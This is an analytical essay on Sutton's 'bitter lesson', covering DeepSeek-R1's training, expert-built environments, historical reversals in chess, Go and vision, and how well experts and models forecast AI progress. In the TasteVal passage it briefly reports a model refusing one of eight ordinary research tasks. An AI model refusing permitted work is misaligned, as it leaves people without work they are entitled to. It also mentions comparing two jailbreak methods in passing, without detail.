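Sutton has called language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech (2026). In June 2026 he argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). The proofs that language models found that autumn are hard to reconcile with this. Lean did much of the final checking, but finding a proof is still a discovery when a separate program checks it.

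### Whose knowledge counts

In an ICLR Blogposts article, Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen distinguishes a soft reading of Sutton's essay, that computation has historically beaten human knowledge, from a hard one, that scale is all anyone needs. She thinks few language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, but she doubts that language models are an example of even the soft one.

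Rogers reasons that text is unlike the data in Sutton's opening examples, chess and Go. A game program can generate as many games as needed and select which positions to practice, and the result of every game is reliably correct. Someone has to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concludes that scaling has made language technology more dependent on handcrafted resources.

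She also points out that developers now select training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the older practice of writing hundreds of rules, but with developers collecting hundreds of examples for each pattern instead. This covers common patterns but not rare ones, and nobody knows which are missing.

The usual reply is that Sutton's essay is about what researchers build. He criticizes them because they "tried to build knowledge into their agents", a line Breunig (2025) quotes in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*. A language model learns the rules of Spanish grammar from text that is mostly about other subjects, without anyone writing those rules into it. Rogers accepts that Sutton means researchers' knowledge, which is why she calls training data a loophole.

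Sutton's own examples support the reply. IBM's speech recognizers learned word sequences from human text, and AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labeled. If learning from human data disqualified a system, speech recognition and computer vision, two of the essay's four fields, would no longer support its argument. A language model's knowledge of Spanish is therefore learned, not built in. But calling it learned doesn't remove the limit on scaling, because a method that needs human text can't scale beyond the supply of that text.

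Rogers argues in her slides for the ICLR Blogposts track that training models on additional text they write themselves improves only the form of what they learn. A model can produce more examples of summaries, but it can't supply the facts in them. That is right for facts about the world, such as the meaning of a Kalamang word, but wrong for mathematics and programming, where a checker can confirm that a new result is true. Rogers partly allows for this by limiting her conclusion to domains where human knowledge is a big part of what the system has to model.

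### What people supplied to DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is the main way language models now produce their own training data. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is no longer a leading model, but the company described how it trained R1 in unusual detail. Silver and Sutton also cite R1 as a success for self-generated data.

| Stage | What people supplied | What models and programs produced |
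|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Most of 14.8 trillion tokens of text and code | Predictions of each next token |
| Worked examples | Editing of a few thousand long solutions to make them readable | Drafts of the solutions |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Questions, correct answers and tests for programs | Millions of attempted solutions, and their scores |
| More examples | Questions, and checks on some answers | About 600,000 worked solutions and much of another 200,000 examples, such as pieces of writing |
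| Final reinforcement learning | More questions, and guidelines on helpful and harmless answers | More attempts, some of them scored by learned judges |

In the third stage, the model writes 16 solutions to each question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

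If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, using no worked examples. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps without being shown how. DeepSeek added worked examples for R1 largely because R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages.

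However, R1-Zero could improve only because pretraining had already made it right some of the time. At a 16% success rate per attempt, 16 attempts have a 94% chance of including a right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 16 random guesses would have only a 1.6% chance, and any reward would reinforce a lucky guess instead of sound reasoning. This is the same problem of rare rewards that learned NetHack players faced, and human text largely solves it. Patel made this argument to Sutton, and R1-Zero is good evidence for it.

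R1's training therefore fits Sutton's argument in its methods, which are general at every stage, but not in what the model learned from. The third stage comes closest to the experience he wants, but even there people supplied the questions and the means of checking answers.

It is also unclear how well this kind of training scales. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Ord inferred this from a few published charts of OpenAI's models. Progress in mathematics during 2026 suggests the estimate was too pessimistic, at least for tasks with checkable answers, although the companies haven't published how much computation that progress took.

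### Paying experts for examples

The questions and tests increasingly come from paid specialists. Companies hire doctors, lawyers and scientists to write problems with model answers, and engineers to build *environments*, simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks such as financial modeling in Excel and a program scores the results. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in an essay that Patel quotes, called this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, were programs made of if-then rules that engineers wrote by interviewing specialists. According to Rogers, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, similarly argues that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does.

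Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying the specialists it recruits for AI companies more than $1.5 million a day, or over half a billion dollars a year. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Mechanize, which builds these environments, has said that each takes one engineer about a week and targets one failure seen in a leading model. The leading companies don't publish what share of their models' ability comes from such material, so outsiders can't tell how much training in 2026 depends on it.

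Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI also considers that term misleading, because it covers both better algorithms and better data. Some of the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score may therefore come from better data.

A fairly small-scale pretraining experiment by the Dwarkesh Podcast compared improvements in open model designs, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2, with improvements in open text collections over the same period. Most of the progress came from the text. The researchers warn against naively concluding that the work on models hardly mattered.

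Better text doesn't necessarily require more expert labor, though. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, and some use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Those classifiers replace people's votes with learning, as Sutton would expect. The experiment also didn't cover the later stages of training, where companies use most of their expert-made material.

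The comparison with expert systems is fair about the labor but less so about the result. A rule applies only where its conditions hold, and every new rule can conflict with the old ones. What a network learns from one example can also help with other tasks, and developers can add a million examples without making the program more complicated. This removes the main way, in Sutton's account, that human knowledge inhibits progress. Cost remains a problem if each skill needs its own environment. If each environment took an engineer a week to build, a thousand would take about 20 years of work. A large company can easily afford that, but jobs involve far more than a thousand skills.

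Patel thinks the companies' behavior shows that they expect this problem to last. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, there is little point in training them on every piece of office software in advance. He concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately for every user. But much of a job is specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. A company could train a model to do that, but it would need another model, or more training, for the next laboratory's slides.

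One reader replied to Patel that training in enough different environments might produce agents that can work out an unfamiliar job, much as pretraining on varied text produced general knowledge. The reader also suggested that AI agents could eventually find their own weaknesses and build environments to fix them. People would then supply much less of the training material, and its cost would fall with the price of computation. This should be easiest for tasks like spreadsheets, where a program can check the answer. In the macrophage example, someone who can recognize the cell would still have to label the slides, or the laboratory would need another test to identify it.

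## How consistent the pattern is

Whether language models, chess, speech and the other fields fit Sutton's argument depends on which part of it is meant. The argument contains at least five separate claims: built-in knowledge helps at first, its benefits later level off, it then holds progress back, the breakthrough comes from a rival approach, and almost none of the old knowledge survives the breakthrough. The evidence is very good for some of these claims and poor for others.

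### Grading the claims

Built-in knowledge nearly always helps at first. Systran preserved more meaning than IBM's statistical translator in 1993, and the hand-written NetHack bots easily beat the learned ones. Sutton's claim that it always does is slightly too strong, since restricting a translation system to grammatical phrases made it worse immediately.

Go is the clearest case of leveling off. From 1987 a Taiwanese foundation offered more than a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a head start. When the offer ended after 2001, programs had won only the prizes for head starts of 11 stones or more. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, progress had slowed by 2006, and faster processors didn't help because the best programs' algorithms scaled badly or not at all. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced that year,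 did scale, and *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* describes how programs using it jumped from weak to strong amateur level on the full board with very little prior knowledge of the game. In 2012 the program Zen beat a top professional with a head start of only four stones.

Chess programs with hand-written evaluations never leveled off like this. They kept gaining from faster hardware. When Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. That gap is large, giving the weaker side an expected score of 19%, but it is much smaller than Stockfish's total gain. *PAWN* (2026) puts the original Stockfish at about 2,747 Elo and Stockfish 18 at 3,692, so most of the rise probably came from better search, tuning and hardware.

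The difference probably arose because chess programmers used knowledge to guide a search that could use any amount of computation, while early Go programmers used it to avoid searching. Physics-based weather forecasts resemble chess in this respect, and they also kept improving with faster computers. The gains from domain knowledge level off when people use it in place of computation, but can continue when they use it to direct computation.

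There is much less evidence that built-in knowledge holds progress back. SIFT features did hold back progress in vision, but convolution, which is also built-in knowledge, did not. Sutton also calls the hand-built approach to speech "a colossal waste of researcher's time", which is hard to check because nobody knows what those researchers would have produced otherwise. Some of their work was useful, since statistical recognizers later used the beam search from Harpy, a system with a hand-written grammar.

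Learned methods have replaced some hand-built systems outright and been absorbed into others. AlexNet and IBM's translator took very little from the systems they displaced. In chess, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, and they questioned the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. But Stockfish's developers then retook the lead by adopting a learned evaluation, which they announced in August 2020 in *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. Speech engineers likewise put neural networks into the recognizers they already had. A team with a hand-built system can evidently survive the change if it can replace the parts one at a time.

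### How long the general methods took

Fields differ in how much designed knowledge survives and in how long a general method took to get ahead. For chess, the table's count of that time starts with NeuroChess, a program Thrun presented in the mid-1990s in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*. Search can't mark the start because hand-built chess programs had always relied on it.

| Field | General method first seriously tried | Overtook the best hand-built system | Delay | Designed knowledge in today's best systems |
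|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 1995, learned evaluation | 2017 | About 22 years | Chess-specific rules for which moves to search first or skip |
| Go | 1993, random playouts | 2006–2008 | About 14 years | The rules and, in KataGo, liberties and ladders |
| Speech recognition | 1972, statistical models | About 1987 | About 15 years | Often the mel scale |
| Image recognition | About 1990, convolutional networks | 2012 | About 22 years | Convolution in many smaller models, altered copies of training images |
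| Machine translation | About 1990, statistical models | About 2007 | About 17 years | Almost none for major languages, dictionaries and parsers for some rare ones |
| Olympiad mathematics | About 2021, language models | 2025 (drew level) | About 4 years | None needed for olympiads, Lean's library for checking research proofs |
| Programming contests | 2024, reasoning models without a hand-designed procedure | 2025 | About a year | Sometimes a procedure for revising and submitting programs |
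| Protein structure | 2025, a plain transformer | Not yet | – | Lined-up related sequences, pair records, triangle updates |

These dates involve judgment, especially the starting dates. Thrun mentions the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, which learned by playing against itself. Counting from that program would make the delay in chess 58 years. In translation, 2007 is when Google stopped using Systran, not the date of a controlled comparison. The programming row compares a general model with a hand-designed procedure around an earlier model, which is much easier to beat than a complete hand-built system.

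The short delays near the bottom are not good evidence that reversals are getting faster. Companies had already built general language models for other purposes before entering them in olympiads, so the delays leave out much of the time spent developing them.

Much of the hand-engineered knowledge that remains in AI systems is either exact, like the rules of Go, or so loose that it barely reduces accuracy, like the mel scale. Designers have mostly removed their theories of how people judge a Go position, recognize a dog or construct a sentence. Protein structure prediction is the main exception, because it uses aligned sequences of related proteins.

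The choice of fields also makes Sutton's pattern look more consistent than it is, because people remember famous reversals more readily than quiet failures. Those failures include attempts to repeat backgammon's self-play success in chess, Go and othello. In 2000, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver called the results a "lingering disappointment".

### Nielsen's objection to "ultimately"

Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean in 5, 20 or 100 years, so a researcher can't use the claim to decide whether to rely on domain knowledge, computation or a hybrid for the next five or ten years. The table supports him. Someone who bet on convolutional networks in 1990 was right, but would have waited 22 years, most of a career, to see them win at recognizing photographs.

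NeuroChess comes closest to testing his guess that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. It had more human help than AlphaZero, since its inputs were hand-designed features and it learned partly from grandmaster games. After up to two weeks of training on as many as 20 workstations, it won about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess, a free program with a hand-written evaluation, when both used the same search. When GNU-Chess looked four moves ahead and NeuroChess two, NeuroChess won 11 of 2,400 games.

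NeuroChess often moved its queen to the center in the first few moves, which is usually a blunder. Grandmasters do this only when the queen is safe there, so a central queen was correlated with winning in their games, and the program treated it as a cause. More self-play removed the habit but took far longer. The network also took about 100 times longer to compute than a simple hand-written evaluation, which left less time for search.

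The hardware of 1997 could probably have run a network like AlphaZero's, however. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Leela Chess Zero, with its AlphaZero-style network, would play at about 3,000 Elo on a 200-megahertz Pentium, an ordinary PC processor of the time. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850. (Stockfish 8, with its hand-written evaluation, needed only half as much computation to reach the same level.)

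Training was the real obstacle. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero's training at 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* lists Intel's ASCI Red, then the fastest computer in the world, at 1.07 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the training would have taken more than three years. Epoch AI's figure may leave out the self-play games, which used 5,000 chips, compared with 64 for adjusting the network. If those 5,000 chips ran at their full speed of 92 trillion operations a second for the four hours AlphaZero needed to pass Stockfish, ASCI Red would have needed nearly 200 years to do the same work. That is an upper limit, because chips rarely run at full speed. Nielsen's guess is very likely right on either estimate.

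Chess programs that relied on learning were still well behind hand-engineered ones in 2015. *Giraffe*, published that year, played at the level of an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, on a modern PC. It could beat many engines but was far weaker than the best ones. AlphaZero overtook them two years later, and the previous twenty years of results had given little sign of when that would happen.

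Nielsen also thinks the claim should cover computing in general. Nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator, and he points out that mathematical insight has sped up factoring large integers far more than Moore's law has. Sutton was writing about AI, so these examples don't contradict him directly. Language models now write a lot of ordinary software, and those programs can consist entirely of exact rules.

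Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, offers more useful guidance. He thinks the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This fits many of the cases, including the value of exact camera geometry in 3D reconstruction and the early failure of hand-written rules for judging Go positions. It suggests where a team can expect its hand-built work to last, but not how long a general method will take.

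### What would count against the claim

A claim about what happens "ultimately" is hard to refute, because a defender can always say it is too early to tell when a hand-built system succeeds. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes a similar problem with claims about larger models. The claim that error falls along a particular curve as computation grows would be false if the error stopped falling, but the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge can't be refuted unless someone specifies in advance which abilities and when.

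Researchers could test Sutton's claim by specifying a comparison rather than a deadline. They could take the best system with built-in knowledge and the best general one, give both the same data and computation, and increase these a thousandfold. If the first system's lead did not shrink, and the measured curves showed no sign of crossing later, the result would count against the claim in that field. One such field would be an exception, but several important ones would mean that the lesson is not general.

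Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study of force fields has roughly this form, and the advantage of its networks with built-in geometry grew as computation increased. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of whether general models have replaced specialized ones, says that researchers have taken this argument furthest experimentally in the physical sciences, and notes that nobody has done comparable experiments on systems that work through a language model. But other force-field studies found that a well-designed transformer could match networks with built-in geometry, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result is evidence against Sutton's view but doesn't settle the question, even for molecules.

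The claim that domain knowledge inhibits progress needs a different test, because a general method can win even if the old knowledge did no harm. Researchers would have to add that knowledge to the winning system and see whether the system performs worse at large scale. Convolution and KataGo's extra inputs come closest to such a test so far, and neither shows clear harm.

### Twenty years of vision papers

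Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, looked for the pattern in what researchers write. They took the titles and abstracts of about 200 randomly chosen papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five dimensions:

- learning from data over hand engineering
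- search over hand-written rules of thumb
- ability to improve with more computation
- generality over domain-specific design
- fundamental principles of mathematics and computation over imitation of the brain

Scores for learning and for improvement with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise similarly. This is hard to interpret because the instructions listed gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as a kind of search. The spread of neural networks should therefore have raised the search scores too.

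The three models agreed moderately well on four of the dimensions, with intraclass correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation for fundamental principles was only 0.18. No human experts rated the papers, and language models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

Yousefi and Collins then tested, year by year, whether a paper's total score predicted its citations. The score explained at most 5% of the variation in citations before 2015, 17% in 2015, and 13% in both 2016 and 2017. In 2017, each additional point out of 50 went with about 20% more citations. The score explained between 0.2% and 7% of the variation from 2018 to 2023, and 9% in 2024, when the papers had had only about a month since the conference to collect citations. The link therefore peaked and then declined, although Yousefi and Collins conclude that it became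 stronger over time. Perhaps so many papers used deep learning by 2018 that a high score no longer made one stand out.

The individual dimensions fit Sutton's argument less well. From 2016 to 2021, papers with higher search scores tended to get fewer citations, other scores being equal. But the dimensions overlap a lot, so the estimates of their separate effects are unreliable. The models may also have recognized famous papers from their titles and given them higher scores, which would by itself create a link between scores and citations.

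Better raters would remove some of these problems, but the study would still measure only what vision researchers adopt and cite. It can't show which methods perform better, because researchers also follow fashion and choose methods that suit their hardware. A paper whose hand-designed features beat a neural network on a narrow task would score low on most of these dimensions, however large its advantage.

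## Whether experts can predict it

To decide what to work on this year, a researcher who accepts Sutton's argument still needs some idea of when a general method will outperform hand-engineered ones. Some forecasters have judged this by how hard the problem looked to a specialist. Others have estimated how much computation the problem needed and when that much would become affordable.

### Judging by difficulty and judging by computing power

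In a 1969 letter called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said that general-purpose speech recognition was far away, and that recognizers would stay very limited until they understood speech about as well as a native speaker. He set no date, and "far away" was reasonable, but his condition was wrong. By the mid-1980s, IBM's Tangora could type dictated text from a vocabulary of 20,000 words if the speaker paused between them. It used trigrams, which are statistics about three-word sequences, and had no understanding of English. Pierce's condition seems more accurate for the last few percent of errors, since some of the best recognizers of 2025 contain a large language model.

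In Go, a specialist and an outsider both overestimated how long computers would take to beat humans, by a factor of about five. Thompson and colleagues quote the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or even longer; it took 19. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and knew far more about the state of the art, guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

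But some sceptics were right. In 1997 the computer scientist John Tromp bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a Go match before 2011. He won the bet in December 2010, four games to none, then lost a match to the program Zen just over a year later.

The designers of Deep Blue were among those who based their forecasts on computing power. When they planned their hardware, they expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues later measured. But in 1990 they suggested that their next machine might beat the world champion as soon as 1992, five years too early, because they expected to have the necessary speed sooner than they did.

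Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted in 2007 that a Go machine could reach world-champion level within ten years. His timing was right, but he expected the machine to rely on brute-force search, as Deep Blue had. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the most ambitious forecasts of this kind. In *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up an estimate for the retina to conclude that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The hardware came early, and in 2017 a $700 graphics card could do 10 trillion operations a second. But in 2010 nobody had a program that could use such a supercomputer to think like a person, and the general-purpose robots he expected around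 that year, with roughly the intelligence of a lizard, didn't appear either. His figure covers only the computation needed to run a mind. It leaves out training, which was also the main obstacle to building an AlphaZero in 1997.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a memo in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and ways to keep training numerically stable. The memo came before the first GPT model and two years before Sutton's essay. It describes what followed well, but it gave no dates to check, and people hear about a memo like this because its author turned out to be right. Amodei's dated forecasts have tended to be too early. In March 2025 he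 said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was not true of the software industry that September.

These are a few famous forecasts, so they can't show how accurate either group usually is, but they suggest that the two groups make different errors. Specialists who judged by difficulty mostly expected progress to take longer than it did. Those who judged by computing power were better at identifying what would eventually become possible, but their predictions were sometimes years too early, because a general method needs more than affordable hardware.

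### Learning from surprises

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a more systematic test in August 2021. He set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question, and asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June of each of the next four years. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

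The forecasters' first predictions were inaccurate. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best MATH score was 6.9% when they started. They expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was slower than they expected on a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can resist deliberate interference.

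Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous MATH record was about 7%, so the forecast that proved too low would have been too high if it had come due a day earlier.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023, the record scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, well within the range he considered likely. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU for the second year in a row. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing advances would already give about 74%.

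He also reviewed his reasoning. He had correctly expected larger models to bring most of the gains on MMLU, but he had forgotten that developers usually also train larger models on more data. Two questions are too few to show much about his skill, but reviewing the reasoning behind a forecast can show whether it was lucky or well-founded.

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) answered similar questions in a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions settled so far. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

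| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

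Individual participants in both groups did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate, but still no better than the program's. The comparison somewhat favors the program, since many questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, a forecaster should probably start from the trend and depart from it only with good reason.

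By 2025, one-year forecasts of AI progress had become fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews 421 people's predictions. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

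Longer forecasts were still much too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Less than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, with a complete formal proof in Lean. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's median forecast for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, as 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had already reached that.

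In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own. As a panel member, he predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. AI reached 94% by September. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

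According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. A similar correction works for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75%, which means a year of the scenario would take about 16 months.

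Todd attributes his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on these curves it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

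His review covers a period of unusually fast progress, which makes optimists look skillful. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The questions were also about how quickly the best AI systems would improve, not whether a general method would overtake a hand-built one. But a specialist deciding whether to keep hand-tuning a system has to predict that rate of improvement, and people have repeatedly underestimated it when forecasting more than a year or so ahead.

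### Judging ideas before testing them

Researchers don't usually forecast benchmark records. They choose between ideas, and a few recent experiments test how well they do it.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. Each pair came from a single paper that had tested both methods on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on more of them. The task was to pick the winner from written descriptions with the results removed.

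Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave each of 45 pairs to five who knew the topic. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, picked after the results were known, raised accuracy only to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs, with a program that looked up related papers, scored 64.4%.

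With only 45 pairs, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the gap between the trained model and the experts is uncertain. The evidence that the model learned something is much stronger, because it was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. It was right on 63.6% of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which took researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out.

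Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. This slightly understates the models' performance. A model got credit only if it gave the same answer when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order, so a model that made a new guess each time would have scored 25%.

The trained model may have learned to favor ideas tailored to a specific domain or task, since these often win at the scale of the conference papers it was trained on. It was right 81% of the time when the more tailored idea won, but only 62% of the time when it didn't. Neither the experts nor the model had to predict which idea would gain more from a thousand times the computation, which is what Sutton thinks researchers get wrong.

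Two other tests measure agreement with researchers instead of results. Anthropic built TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Before discussing their ratings, experienced researchers agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time. Anthropic kept the clearer cases. It estimates that a researcher would agree with the final answers 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model it tested. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same areas later published. The agents could identify the directions a field was working on but were much worse at proposing the same concrete approaches.

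Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for judging a program that proposes research ideas. A program that perfectly matched what computer vision researchers published in 2005 would have proposed many hand-designed features, which learned features later outperformed.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments. It sets eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model under test reads the task and describes an experiment in words. To separate the choice of experiments from the ability to program, a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, runs the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The cycle repeats until 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total have passed.

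At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, without AI help in planning or interpreting experiments, and models were compared with the best attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

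The models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computation used, have doubled only about every 15 months. Recent models therefore reach good results much faster, but the quality of those results is improving much more slowly.

The strongest experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result meant anything. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model rarely repeated a run. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions,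 contained a component new to the literature.

In a separate test, models had to predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results of the same project. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the last score will repeat and the maximum accuracy that random variation allows. Their predictions are useful for skipping experiments that will probably fail.

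TasteVal gives quick, reliable feedback and uses at most one chip, so it rewards finding what works best within 40 hours. A method that performs worse at that scale but better at a thousand times the scale would count as a bad choice. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, and they note that they didn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, which is part of research judgment.

### Predicting from small runs

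If experts can't reliably tell which idea is better by reading about it, they can measure how both ideas respond to scale. The curves of error against data or computation suggest a procedure:

1. Train both methods at several small sizes, increasing the data or computation by a constant factor each time. Tune each method separately at every size, and repeat some runs to see how much the results vary by chance.
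2. Compare how fast the errors fall, not which error is lower now.
3. Extend both curves to estimate the crossover point. Leave out the largest run at first and check that the smaller ones predict it.
4. Find out whether that much data or computation will exist, and when.

Suppose a team gets these results:

| Training examples | Hand-built system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 40.0% |
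| 10,000 | 14.2% | 22.5% |
| 100,000 | 10.0% | 12.6% |

The hand-built system has a lower error rate at every data size tested. But each tenfold increase in data cuts its error by 29% and the general system's by 44%. If this continues, the general system will overtake it at about a million examples. A team whose data double every year will have that many in a little over three years. For a language with 200 speakers, nobody will ever collect that much data, so the hand-built system is the better choice.

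The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the slopes. The two scaling exponents here are 0.15 and 0.25, a difference of 0.10. If the true difference is 0.05, the crossover moves from one million examples to about ten million, and the wait grows from three years to nearly seven. An error floor that hasn't yet begun to flatten the curve can cause an even larger mistake.

Companies already use the first part of this procedure to plan large training runs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error at predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Forecasting where one method will overtake another is harder than forecasting a single method's performance, because errors in both curves affect the estimate of where they cross.

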